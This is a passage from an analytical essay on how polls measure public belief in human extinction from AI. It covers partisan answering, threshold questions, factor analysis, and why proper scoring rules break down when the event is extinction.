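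0.7w > 0.3w + b, so w > 2.5b

Without a payment, even a tiny b is enough to make her say "rose". If b is 10 cents, a payment of more than 25 cents will change her answer. But if she has no idea and gives each answer a 50% chance, she expects to gain 0.5w + b from the partisan answer and only 0.5w from the other, so she picks the partisan answer however large the payment is. To get her to say "don't know" instead, the researchers have to pay her more than 0.5w + b for that answer.

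In the published experiments, small payments for correct and "don't know" answers sharply reduced the gap between the parties. Bullock and colleagues conclude that the apparent gap in factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real", and add that people often recognise their own ignorance. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) also paid respondents for correct answers and saw partisan gaps shrink. They found that adding a partisan cue to a question led more people to pick the answer that suited their party.

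A sceptic can object that the payments changed what people thought they were being asked to do. A Republican might believe that the government falsifies unemployment figures, and be sure that the real rate is 8% while knowing that the official rate is 5%. If a researcher offers him money for the correct answer, he will say 5%, because he expects the researcher to mark it by the official statistics. The gap between the parties shrinks, but his belief hasn't changed and the researcher no longer sees it. In effect, the payment adds "according to the government" to the question, just as Kahan added "according to the theory of evolution" to his.

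If this happened often, part of the 55% reduction came from sincere believers guessing at the expected answer. The remaining gap could also include cheerleading by people who valued giving the partisan answer more than the prize. So we can't use the 55% to estimate how much partisan disagreement is insincere. The reduction does show that people's answers to factual questions depend on what they expect to get from answering, which would be hard to explain if everyone just reported their beliefs.

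Researchers can't run the same experiment on extinction, for reasons that a later section explains. They could pay people for correct answers to questions about AI whose answers will be known within a year. But that would test whether people answer those questions to support their side rather than to report what they believe, and they might do so more or less often when asked about extinction.

### Liberals and conservatives on AI

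YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026:

| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

A change in who calls themselves liberal can't easily explain this rise. Suppose nobody changed their mind and the concerned share rose only because unconcerned people dropped the label. Of every 100 liberals in 2023, 42 were concerned and 58 were not. For the concerned share to reach 61%, 31 of those 58 would have had to stop calling themselves liberal. Most of the rise must have come from people becoming more concerned.

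Respondents may have come to think extinction is more likely. AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, and liberals and conservatives don't read the same news about them. Liberals and conservatives may also disagree about who is keeping the technology safe. The Blaze reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing artificial superintelligence in September 2026 and that President Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the AI race. Trump's opposition gives liberals who think only strict laws can prevent a disaster a reason to raise their estimates of the risk, while conservatives who think a Chinese lead is the greater danger have a reason to lower theirs.

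The other explanation is identity. AI has become an issue in the midterm elections, and worry about it may now be one of the opinions that mark a person as liberal. Consistent with this, Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports a similar reversal on the increased use of AI in daily life. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, but by June 2026 the figures were 49% and 56%. Most of the recent change came from the ends of the political spectrum. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, with no significant change among moderates in either party. We would expect this pattern if party loyalty drove the answers, because the most committed people should adopt a new party position first. But they also tend to follow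 the news most closely, so they might also be the first to change a sincere belief.

The timing also suggests that some concern about AI is partisan. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in each of Pew's surveys from 2021 to 2024, when a Democrat was president. The parties were almost level in 2025, and Democrats were more concerned in 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy notes a similar pattern in beliefs about the economy. Republicans overestimate inflation and unemployment under a Democratic president, and Democrats make the opposite mistake. Payments can reduce partisan differences of this kind. But the surveys cover only one change of president, and people who distrust the party in power may sincerely expect it to handle AI badly.

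The Politico poll, which asked about risk rather than concern, found a smaller gap between the parties. Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to choose the highest level of risk, but 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters saw a "significant" risk. In total, 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Harris voters saw at least a "moderate" risk. That 11-point gap compares with YouGov's 17-point gap on concern, although the two pollsters grouped people differently. If the difference is real, liberals have become more concerned partly for reasons other than thinking extinction more likely. A pollster could check this by asking the same people every year for a numerical probability as well as their level of concern.

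### The 2023 statement on extinction

Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll asked US adults whether they agreed with a public statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. The signatories, including many AI researchers and executives, called for the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59% of US adults agreed and 26% disagreed.

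The sentence contains a factual premise, that AI poses some risk of extinction, and a judgment about priorities. A person has to accept the premise to agree with all of it, but she could put the risk at only 0.1% and still agree if she thinks governments should take a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction seriously. Someone who disagrees may reject the premise, or may accept it and think that pandemics deserve the money. The poll therefore doesn't measure how many people believe in the risk or how large they think it is.

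Rethink Priorities also asked the same people whether they *supported* the statement, and 58% did. "Agree" seems to call for a judgment of fact and "support" for a judgment of policy, so people who distinguished between them might have answered differently. The near-identical results may mean that most people reacted to the statement as a whole. But respondents saw both questions in the same survey, in random order, and may have given the same answer to be consistent.

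In the same poll, 68% worried at most "only a little bit" about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. Since 59% agreed with the statement, at least 27% of US adults must have agreed without worrying much. These answers are compatible, because a person can want her government to guard against nuclear war without thinking about it day to day. But they show that agreement with a public priority is a poor guide to personal concern, and Rethink Priorities adds that such agreement may not translate into support for specific policies either.

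### Likely, but not a top issue

The Argument's poll presents a similar puzzle, as a quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two issues. Jain's totals are 27% who thought it likely and 6% who ranked AI, so about 2% of voters did both. People who called extinction likely were hardly more inclined to rank AI as a top issue than people who didn't. Roughly 7% of them ranked it, compared with between 5% and 6% of the other voters (about 4 in 73), though these figures are sensitive to rounding.

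Respondents can sincerely believe that AI will end humanity and still leave it out of a list of two issues, for several reasons. The omission therefore doesn't show that they didn't believe it, even if it seems that anyone who expects the end of humanity should care about it more than about petrol prices.

Voters may discount the future. At 3% a year, a harm in 2100 counts about 11% as much as the same harm in 2026 (1 ÷ 1.03^74 ≈ 0.11). They may also expect extinction to come long after they and their children are dead, and care less about strangers. Or they may feel helpless. Nearly everyone is certain that they will die, but hardly anyone tells a pollster that death is a top issue, because they don't expect any candidate to prevent it. Similarly, a voter who thinks that neither party can or will stop a dangerous AI has reason to vote on other issues.

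The issue question also allows only two choices, so a voter who ranks AI third looks the same as one who never thinks about it. People may also read it as a question about what affects them now or what the candidates are arguing over. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compares this with abortion, where polls before the end of Roe v. Wade didn't show how strongly voters would react once it happened.

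A better test of sincerity would start with people to whom these explanations don't apply. Pollsters could ask everyone who calls extinction likely when they expect it and whether a government could prevent it, then have them rate the importance of AI on its own instead of choosing two issues from a list. If people who expected extinction within ten years and thought a government could stop it still called AI unimportant, it would be hard to take their answer about extinction literally. They might have been expressing an attitude or using "likely" to mean a chance well below one half.

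## Question designs and statistical models that separate the parts

Pollsters who suspect that anger or worry has affected answers about likelihood can ask about each attitude separately. Separate questions are easy to add, and several surveys have used them, but a respondent's overall feeling about AI can still influence all her answers. In stronger designs, pollsters ask each respondent for two numbers and compare them, or change one detail in the question and see which answers change.

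### A separate question for each attitude

In 2023 Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents could read YouGov's question about concern as asking about probability, severity, anxiety or some mixture. Its own April poll therefore asked separately about worry in daily life and the likelihood of extinction. Worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction. People who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more likely to support a pause in AI research, but the link between this belief and support for regulation was not robust. If a single feeling had determined all the answers, we would expect these links to be about equally strong.

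Zhang and Dafoe's survey of global risks had separated likelihood from impact a few years earlier. GovAI (2019), their report on the survey, defines a global risk as an event that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Each respondent considered five risks, drawn at random from a list of 15, and rated how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Respondents gave the use of weapons of mass destruction an average likelihood of 49% and the highest impact rating, 3.0 on a scale up to 4. They rated AI low on both likelihood and impact.

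The average likelihoods are too high to take literally, since together they imply that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within ten years. GovAI suspects that many people chose answers near the middle of the scale, and warns against reading the numbers as absolute probabilities.

Respondents' beliefs about likelihood may also affect their impact ratings. When Zhang and Dafoe asked how important various AI problems were, respondents rated failures that could kill a tenth of humanity as less important than AI systems that might physically harm their users. GovAI's explanation is that people discounted the larger disaster because it seemed less likely. It suspects they did the same in the impact ratings, and mentions the low scores for synthetic biology and for a failure to address climate change. That can't explain the climate change score, because GovAI's Appendix C gives climate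 change an average likelihood of 56%, higher than for weapons of mass destruction, and an impact of only 2.25. If people had lowered their impact ratings for unlikely events, they should have lowered the rating for weapons more. Still, a question about severity should ask how bad the event would be *if it happened, however unlikely you think it is*.

People disagree about how bad extinction would be, though pollsters usually treat its severity as obvious. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans whether extinction within the next 100 years would be good or bad. About 66% said bad, 27% said neither and 7% said good. Someone in the last two groups may think AI will probably kill everyone and still be unconcerned about it. Pollsters who ask about severity should also specify what to compare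 extinction with. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, discuss the view that extinction is bad mainly because everybody alive would die. That view implies extinction is not much worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, but people who care about future generations may think it far worse.

The best sign that separate questions can distinguish expectations from policy preferences comes from politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 officials in 2022 and another 500 in 2023. In 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI, yet the parties had similar views on most questions about what AI would do by 2050. The officials therefore don't seem to have derived their expectations from their policy preferences,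 since that would have produced a party gap in both. However, officials work on policy professionally and may be better than most people at separating the two. About half also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so the parties may agree on its effects partly because neither has thought much about them.

Randomizing the order of separate questions can show whether answering one affects the answers to another. Suppose half the respondents give a probability before they rate their worry, and the other half give it afterwards. If the second half's probabilities average 5 points higher, the worry question has added 5 points. If the two halves agree, worry may still have influenced both, because people can be worried before the survey begins. Researchers can also randomize wording. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a survey that asked separately about likelihood,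 confidence and government priority, and tested whether "be wiped out" gets different estimates from "go extinct". The two phrases describe much the same event, so higher estimates for "wiped out" would suggest that people were responding to the violence of the phrase.

### How likely would it have to be?

Whether someone wants action depends both on how probable she thinks a disaster is and on how much risk she will accept. Suppose she thinks extinction would be a harm of size h, and that halting AI development would remove the risk at a certain cost of k. If she goes by expected harm, she should want the halt when

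p × h > k, so p > k/h

Her *action threshold*, the probability of extinction above which she wants the halt, is k/h. Pollsters can ask for it directly, with a question such as "How likely would extinction have to be before you wanted a halt?", and compare her answer with how likely she thinks extinction is. Two people who both put the probability of extinction at 5% may disagree about a halt because one has a threshold of 1% and the other 30%.

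The comparison also works when respondents' percentages are inaccurate. A respondent who writes 5% to mean "very small" will probably inflate small thresholds in the same way. As long as she uses the scale consistently, we can tell whether her estimate is above her threshold without knowing what either number means to her.

Coleman and colleagues used this design for extinction from any cause. They asked 185 Americans how likely extinction was in the next 100 years, and how likely it would have to be this century for preventing it to be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answers were 5% and 30%, and 71.4% of respondents set the threshold above their own estimate. In a Chinese sample of 143, the medians were 15% and 40%, and 64.3% set the threshold higher. So most respondents in both samples seem to consider extinction a real possibility, but not likely enough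 for preventing it to be the top priority.

Yet 62.7% of the same Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction *should* be the very highest priority. Since 71.4% had said that extinction wasn't likely enough to come first, at least 34% must have given both answers. They probably agreed with the statement as a way of saying that extinction matters. The statement mentioned no other issue, and when the team asked another sample to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. A pollster who asked only for agreement, without the threshold question, would have overstated the priority people give to extinction.

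It is less clear whether people use their thresholds when they decide what they want. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half were first asked how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to deserve top priority. The world has about 8,000 times as many people, so by numbers alone, someone who would give the city top priority at a 40% risk should do the same for the world at 0.005%. The median threshold for human extinction fell only from 20% to 9.5%. When participants then rated their preference between reducing extinction risks and tackling ordinary issues on a scale from −3 to +3, the two groups averaged 0.54 and 0.64, too close to count as different.

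Coleman and colleagues take this as evidence that people don't base their priorities mainly on probabilities and thresholds. But the arithmetic allows another reading.

 

The city question lowered the share of people whose threshold exceeded their own estimate from 75.1% to 62.7%, or by about 12 percentage points. If that 12% of people had each moved one full point towards extinction on the priority scale, the average would have risen by only 0.12. It rose by 0.10, but the experiment was too small to distinguish this from no change, so people may use their thresholds after all.

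A stated threshold can be a policy preference in another form, since someone who opposes a halt on principle can say 90% just to rule it out. Labels on the scale can also influence answers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked how confident people would need to be that an AI system had experiences before they gave it any moral consideration. The median was 67% among 825 US adults and 65% among 582 AI researchers. The scale labelled 65% "moderately confident", so many respondents may have picked the phrase rather than the number.

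### Same probability, different story

An experiment can give everyone the same information about probability and vary the severity of the outcome. Suppose respondents read that inspectors put the chance of an AI system failing at a power company this year at between 1% and 10%. Half are told that a failure would leave a town without electricity for an hour, and the other half that it would kill a thousand hospital patients. Everyone then estimates the chance of a failure. If the hospital group gives higher estimates, severity has raised them.

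The poisoned orchard worked this way, with a picture in place of the inspectors. The stories about absent mothers varied blame, and Campbell and Kay varied the remedy. A range works better than a single figure, because people who have just read "2%" will mostly write 2%, and the experiment becomes a test of memory. Researchers also need large groups. In Coleman and colleagues' US surveys, percentage answers about extinction had a standard deviation of roughly 25 points. With 100 people in each version, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

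25 × √(2/100) ≈ 3.5 points

which is as large as the effects in the orchard. With 2,000 in each version it is 0.8 points.

Researchers can easily vary the remedy in a survey question, but not the severity of extinction itself. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, public or private control, and national or international rules. People chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. Because the proposals varied at random, this difference is an effect of the proposals rather than of who read them. Lundgren and Tallberg measured policy choices, but a similar experiment could show each person one proposal and then ask how likely AI is to cause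 a catastrophe. If people gave lower probabilities after reading about a remedy they disliked, aversion to the remedy would be affecting their likelihood answers.

Another experiment by Coleman and colleagues came close to testing whether people mix an event's chance with its impact, though it wasn't designed to. They gave half of 568 participants a 10 to 15 minute lesson on expected value that had them practise estimating the two separately and then multiplying them. The lesson was meant to make extinction a higher priority, and it didn't. But the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% among people who took the lesson and 12% among those who didn't, and the means were 15.2% and 24.1%.

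The lesson's method gives no information about how likely extinction is. The trained group may have given lower estimates because people who had learned to judge severity separately stopped adding it to the probability. If so, more than half of the untrained group's median came from something other than credence. But the lesson also included unlikely disasters, such as a volcanic eruption, which may have pulled answers down, as the rare examples may have done in the forecasting tournament. The trained group also had comprehension checks, so it may have lost more of its careless members, but the team dropped only 37 people from the whole experiment, so these exclusions can't explain much. A third group that saw the same unlikely disasters without learning to separate chance from impact would show which explanation is right.

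Blame is the hardest thing to vary on its own, because respondents may treat a company's motives as evidence of how careful it is. Researchers therefore need to ask respondents how careful they think the company is, to check whether the story also changed that belief.

### Asking people what they meant

Experiments can show that something raised people's answers, but not what they had in mind when they answered. Researchers can ask about this in a *cognitive interview*, in which respondents answer a survey question and explain how they understood it and reached their answer, often while thinking aloud.

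AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes this kind of testing for a large survey of AI researchers, which had 2,778 respondents in 2023. Test respondents took the survey while telling the organisers what they thought the questions meant. Most of the extinction questions asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and in comments on the survey itself, some researchers wrote about outcomes other than extinction. AI Impacts concedes that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction. A planner who read the median of 5% as the chance that everyone dies could therefore overestimate that chance, even if every respondent gave the probability they believed.

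AI Impacts also argues that "5%" is unlikely to stand for something tiny, because a person whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%. This is a fair defence of the researchers' median, but a poor one for polls of the public, where 1% was the most common answer in 2023. AI Impacts itself wouldn't be surprised if many answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent. An interviewer could test this by asking people who answered 1% whether half a percent, or a thousandth of a percent, would have expressed their view equally well.

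Interviews can also show whether someone held a belief before being asked about it. Rethink Priorities cites a survey in which the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name, in their own words, the three most likely causes of extinction by 2100. About 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI. When YouGov put AI on a list, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about it. Many of them may never have considered the danger before reading the question, and a probability someone makes up on the spot is likely to depend heavily on how they feel at the time.

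People can only explain what they have noticed, though. If Harris is right that people adjust their beliefs and not just their reported answers, a respondent who has raised her estimate to be on the safe side will sincerely defend the higher number. Others may hide what they think, and an indirect question may work better for them. In its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked what share of the population thought extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, although only 9% of respondents rated it that likely themselves. Rethink Priorities couldn't tell whether some respondents had understated their own belief and been more honest about others, or had misjudged what other people think.

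More cognitive interviews may be coming. *The End of the World*, a project description from the Oregon Research Institute, lists them alongside focus groups, surveys and experiments on how the public sees extinction risks.

### One attitude behind many answers

When a survey has separate questions, an analyst can check whether the answers are correlated. In YouGov's 2023 poll, the shares concerned about nine causes of extinction ranged from 66% for nuclear weapons to 25% for an alien invasion. If concern about each cause had been independent of the others, about 0.07% of people would have been concerned about all nine (the product of the nine shares) and 0.3% about none. The actual figures were 10% and 17%. People concerned about an alien invasion tend to be concerned about infertility too, so some general factor must influence the answers. It could be a gloomy outlook or a habit of choosing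 the same response each time.

*Factor analysis* is a method for describing such patterns. It explains the correlations between many answers by a few unobserved quantities, called factors. For AI extinction, we might try a model with two:

answer = a × attitude + b × credence + error

Attitude here is a general feeling against AI, which combines dread, disapproval and the wish for regulation. Each question has its own values of a and b, called *loadings*, which say how strongly its answers depend on each factor. If we measure everything in standard deviations and assume that attitude and credence are unrelated, the correlation between questions 1 and 2 is

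a₁ × a₂ + b₁ × b₂

The table shows two invented sets of loadings for the same four questions. In the mixed reading, the percentage people state depends equally on attitude and credence, while in the credence reading it depends almost entirely on credence.

| Question | Mixed reading: attitude | Mixed reading: credence | Credence reading: attitude | Credence reading: credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
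| Chance of extinction by 2100, in percent | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Year when the chance reaches 10% (earlier scores higher) | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Worry | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Support for a halt | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

These readings have very different consequences for a planner. Attitude accounts for 36% of the variation in the stated percentage in the mixed reading (0.60²) and about 1% in the credence reading (0.12²). Yet they fit the data equally well. The correlation between the stated percentage and worry, for example, is

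mixed reading: 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.00 = 0.48

credence reading: 0.12 × 0.64 + 0.84 × 0.48 = 0.48

and the other five correlations match too. Nor is either reading far-fetched. Perhaps people worry about AI because they dislike it, and their dislike also raises the percentage they state. Or perhaps they state what they believe, and worry partly because they believe it, as sensible people should.

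We can't tell which reading is right by using a bigger sample or adding questions, since we can convert the loadings of any new question from one reading to the other. Analysts get a single answer from factor analysis by adding an assumption, for instance that answers about worry don't depend on credence. If the assumption is false, as this one almost certainly is, the factor they label "credence" will be something else.

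### The same belief by two methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed another way to check what a set of questions measures. In their *multitrait-multimethod* comparison, researchers measure at least two traits, such as credence and worry, by at least two methods. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree more closely than measures of different traits by the same method. Otherwise, the answers reflect the method more than the trait.

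Suppose that respondents in the invented example give both the percentage and their worry on sliders, and type in the year. The percentage and the year measure the same trait by different methods, and correlate at

0.60 × 0.48 + 0.60 × 0.64 ≈ 0.67

The percentage and worry questions measure different traits by the same method, and their answers correlate at 0.48. The questions pass because this is below 0.67. But some people may push every slider far to the right whatever the question. If this habit has a loading of 0.5 on each slider, it adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the correlation, raising it to 0.73. The questions then fail, although nobody's credence or worry has changed.

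Survey data suggest that this test could be hard to pass. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's GovAI report, covers machines that can do almost any economically relevant task better than a typical human. People's expectations of whether such machines would be good or bad for humanity correlated at 0.69 with their support for developing them. Expectation and support are different traits rated on similar scales, so a second measure of the expectation would have to correlate with the first at more than 0.69 to pass. In the same survey, support for developing AI and support for developing these more advanced machines correlated at only 0.61.

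Asking people to name a year is a promising second method. Dreksler and colleagues asked some people for the probability that AI systems would have experiences by a given date, and others for the date at which the probability would reach a given level. The public's median probability was 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2050, which is consistent with those figures. Overall, the forecasts from the two methods did not differ significantly. But respondents asked for a date could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts too early.

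Passing the comparison doesn't show that the measures capture credence. Two measures of likelihood can agree because both measure credence or because the same dread has raised both. In the invented example, the correlations are 0.67 and 0.48 under either explanation.

### Changing one part at random

A randomised change can decide between the two readings. Suppose half the respondents read a paragraph that makes them dislike AI companies but tells them nothing about the danger. The paragraph changes attitude and leaves credence alone, so each answer should move in proportion to its attitude loading. For every point that worry rises, the stated percentage should rise by

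mixed reading: 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75

credence reading: 0.12 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.19

both in standard deviations. The researchers don't need to know how strongly the paragraph affects attitude, because they can see how much worry has risen. If it rises by 0.20, the percentage should rise by 0.15 in the mixed reading and by about 0.04 in the credence reading. With a standard deviation of 25 points, that means a rise of nearly 4 points or of about 1. Groups of 2,000 are large enough to tell these apart.

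The method depends on the paragraph changing only attitude, so here too the researchers have to ask how careful readers think the companies are.

### A questionnaire for AI extinction

The following design would need about 4,000 adults. Everyone first reads that specialists' estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 run from well below 1% to more than 10%, and that outside inspectors have rated a leading AI company's safety work as average. A computer then makes three independent random assignments:

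- Half the respondents read that the company's owner will spend the profits on children's hospitals, and half that he will spend them on yachts.
- Half read that lawmakers are considering regular safety inspections, and half that they are considering a ban on all new AI models.
- Half answer questions 1 to 3 before questions 4 to 9, and half answer them afterwards. Question 10 always comes last.

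| No. | Question | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that AI will cause the death of every human being before 2100? You may use decimals. | Stated probability |
| 2 | Is that number an estimate, or do you have no idea? | Whether there is a belief to report |
| 3 | In what year, if ever, will the chance that AI has already caused human extinction reach 10%? | Stated probability by another method |
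| 4 | If AI did kill everyone, however unlikely you think that is, how much worse would it be than a disaster that killed half of humanity? | Severity |
| 5 | How much did you worry about AI in the past week? | Worry |
| 6 | Is the company's owner acting wrongly by building advanced AI? | Moral disapproval |
| 7 | How careful is the company about safety? | Belief about the company's care |
| 8 | Should the government halt the development of more powerful AI? | Policy preference |
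| 9 | How high would the chance in question 1 have to be before you wanted a halt? | Action threshold |
| 10 | How did you choose your answer to question 1, and what did you imagine happening? | Meaning of the answer |

The most important comparison is between people who read about hospitals and people who read about yachts. The yacht version should increase disapproval in question 6, or the story hasn't worked. If it also raises the stated probability in question 1 but doesn't change the judgment of care in question 7, disapproval has affected the probability people state. Comparing the two proposals also shows whether disliking a ban lowers that probability. The researchers should compare medians and the shares above 1% and 10% as well as averages, because a respondent who moves from 0.001% to 1% multiplies her answer by a thousand but hardly affects the average.

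The same data allow several other checks. Anyone who answers 10% or more to question 1 should give a year no later than 2100 in question 3, and anyone who answers less should give a later year or say "never". Answers to question 1 should correlate more strongly with answers to question 3 than with worry. People whose probability exceeds their threshold in question 9 should mostly want a halt in question 8. Question order should not affect answers to question 1. If any of these checks fails, answers to question 10 can help explain why, because respondents may give reasons, such as "I'm sick of these companies", that correlations can't reveal.

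Before they begin, the researchers should decide which result would count against the credence reading. A reasonable choice is a rise of 3 points or more in the average answer to question 1 among people who read about yachts, with no change in question 7. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 1.6 points, so chance would rarely produce a rise that large. If the difference is close to zero, disapproval of the owner adds little to the stated probability. That result wouldn't rule out a large effect of dread, because the questionnaire measures worry but doesn't vary it.

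## Paying for honest probabilities, and why extinction defeats it

Researchers could pay partisans for correct answers about unemployment because they could look the answers up. They can't look up the right probability of an event, and neither outcome proves a forecast of 30% wrong. But since the 1950s statisticians have known how to set payments so that people earn the most, on average, by stating the probability they actually believe.

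### The quadratic rule

A payment scheme with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. *Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) uses a popular one, the quadratic rule. The respondent states a probability q between 0 and 1, then receives 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. If the maximum payment is $100, someone who says 10% gets $19 if the event happens and $99 if it doesn't.

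If her credence is p, her expected payment is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × (1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Her answer affects only the last term, a penalty that disappears when q = p. If her credence is 10%, she expects $91 if she says 10% and $87 if she says 30%, so exaggerating to make a political point costs her an expected $4.

The penalty for misreporting a very small probability is tiny. A respondent who believes the probability is 1 in 30 million but says 2% loses 4 cents on average. Even if the rule worked for extinction, it would give people almost no reason to choose carefully between the forecasting tournament's two medians. A logarithmic rule is stricter because it pays according to the logarithm of the probability the respondent gave to what happened. With the same unit, someone who believes 2% but says 1 in 30 million loses about $25 on average. But she would owe more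 than $1,700 if the event happened, and few poll respondents would agree to that.

The calculation also assumes that she cares only about her average payment. People who dislike risk can make their payments in the two cases more similar by moving their answer towards 50%. Someone who values a payment by its square root and believes the probability is 10% does best by answering about 17%.

Researchers can avoid this by paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, so that the answer changes only the chance of winning. But such schemes confuse people. In the experiments of *Belief Elicitation*, participants knew the right probability and had clear information about the scheme, yet more than 40% of reports were wrong and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. They did better when the researchers withheld the numbers behind the payments. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief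 Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared two such schemes with a plain unpaid question. Participants found the paid versions harder, and the theoretical advantages didn't always produce better data.

### When the event changes what money is worth

In 1988 Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed how lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes perform when respondents have a *stake* in the event, meaning that they will be richer or poorer if it happens, whatever the researcher pays them. All three methods can produce an answer that differs from the respondent's credence if she has a stake and values an extra dollar less the richer she is. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) reprints the analysis.

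Let m₁ be what an extra dollar is worth to her if the event happens, and m₀ what it is worth if it doesn't. For small payments, we can treat both as fixed. Under the quadratic rule, raising q slightly adds 2(1 − q) per unit to her payment if the event happens and takes away 2q per unit if it doesn't. She should raise her answer until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

p × m₁ × (1 − q) = (1 − p) × m₀ × q

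Rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × m₁/m₀

The odds she reports are the odds she believes, multiplied by the value of a dollar to her if the event happens relative to its value if it doesn't. A homeowner who gives a flood a 20% chance believes the odds are 1 to 4. If she would need money three times as badly after a flood, she should report odds of 3 to 4, or 43%. A shareholder who gives a takeover a 20% chance, and would be so rich afterwards that a dollar would matter half as much, should report odds of 1 to 8, or 11%.

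| Value of a dollar if the event happens, relative to its value if not | Best answer at a credence of 20% | Best answer at a credence of 50% | Best answer at a credence of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 75% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 33% | 98% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Human extinction belongs in the bottom row. Nobody would be alive to spend the money, so m₁ is zero. A respondent can only spend the 1 − q² she gets if humanity survives, and that payment is largest when q = 0. Her best answer is therefore 0%, whether she thinks extinction is nearly impossible or almost certain. Paying respondents would be worse than not paying them, because an unpaid respondent at least has no financial reason to hide her belief.

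Asking about a lesser catastrophe, such as one that kills a tenth of humanity, doesn't solve the problem, because survivors might need money desperately or might find that it no longer buys anything. If we know only that an extra dollar would be worth between 0.1 and 10 times as much with the catastrophe as without it (the ratio m₁/m₀), an answer of 10% is compatible with any credence from about 1% to 53%.

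Armantier and Treich tested the effect of stakes in a 301-person experiment with current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Participants reported probabilities for rolls of two ten-sided dice, so the researchers knew the correct answers. The quadratic rule paid up to 4,000 CFA francs (about $9), and some participants also got a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. An extra franc should be slightly less valuable to someone who also gets the bonus, and participants offered a bonus did report significantly lower probabilities.

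Raising the maximum payment tenfold, to slightly more than a graduate's starting monthly salary, made the answers more biased. With imaginary payments, the answers were noisier but less biased. This is somewhat reassuring for pollsters, who rarely pay respondents for accuracy.

Paying people for honest probabilities is also harder when they can bet on the event. Armantier and Treich show that if a risk-averse person can bet at even odds, she should report exactly 50% across a range of credences and adjust the size of her bet instead. An analyst who saw only her report would learn very little about her belief.

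### What choices leave out

An analyst who gives up on payments and infers belief from what people do or support can still be misled. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a well-known example from decision theory in which Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In one version, he gives it a 50% chance of success, but if she dies, nothing will matter to him, including money. He therefore bets every dollar on success. An observer who inferred his beliefs from his bets would conclude that he thought her death impossible.

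Extinction need not be a matter of indifference in policy choices, since people can care a great deal about preventing it. But then we see only how much they care and how likely they think it is in combination. Consider whether unrestricted AI would kill everyone, and call the case where it would "dangerous" and the other "safe". A voter with a credence of p in "dangerous" values a policy a at

p × v(a, dangerous) + (1 − p) × v(a, safe)

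where v is how good the policy's result would be in each case. Suppose a halt prevents extinction in the dangerous case and wastes a tax of x dollars in the safe one. The first voter has a credence of 1% and values preventing extinction at $990,000, after the tax. The second has a credence of 50% and values it at $10,000. They support the halt if

first voter: 0.01 × 990,000 > 0.99 × x, so x < 10,000

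second voter: 0.50 × 10,000 > 0.50 × x, so x < 10,000

Both will pay up to $10,000, although one thinks extinction is fifty times as likely as the other does. In general, if we multiply the odds of a state by any positive number and divide the value of everything that happens in that state by the same number, every choice stays the same. So we can't infer a voter's credence from her support for a halt or her willingness to pay for one unless we already know how bad she thinks extinction would be.

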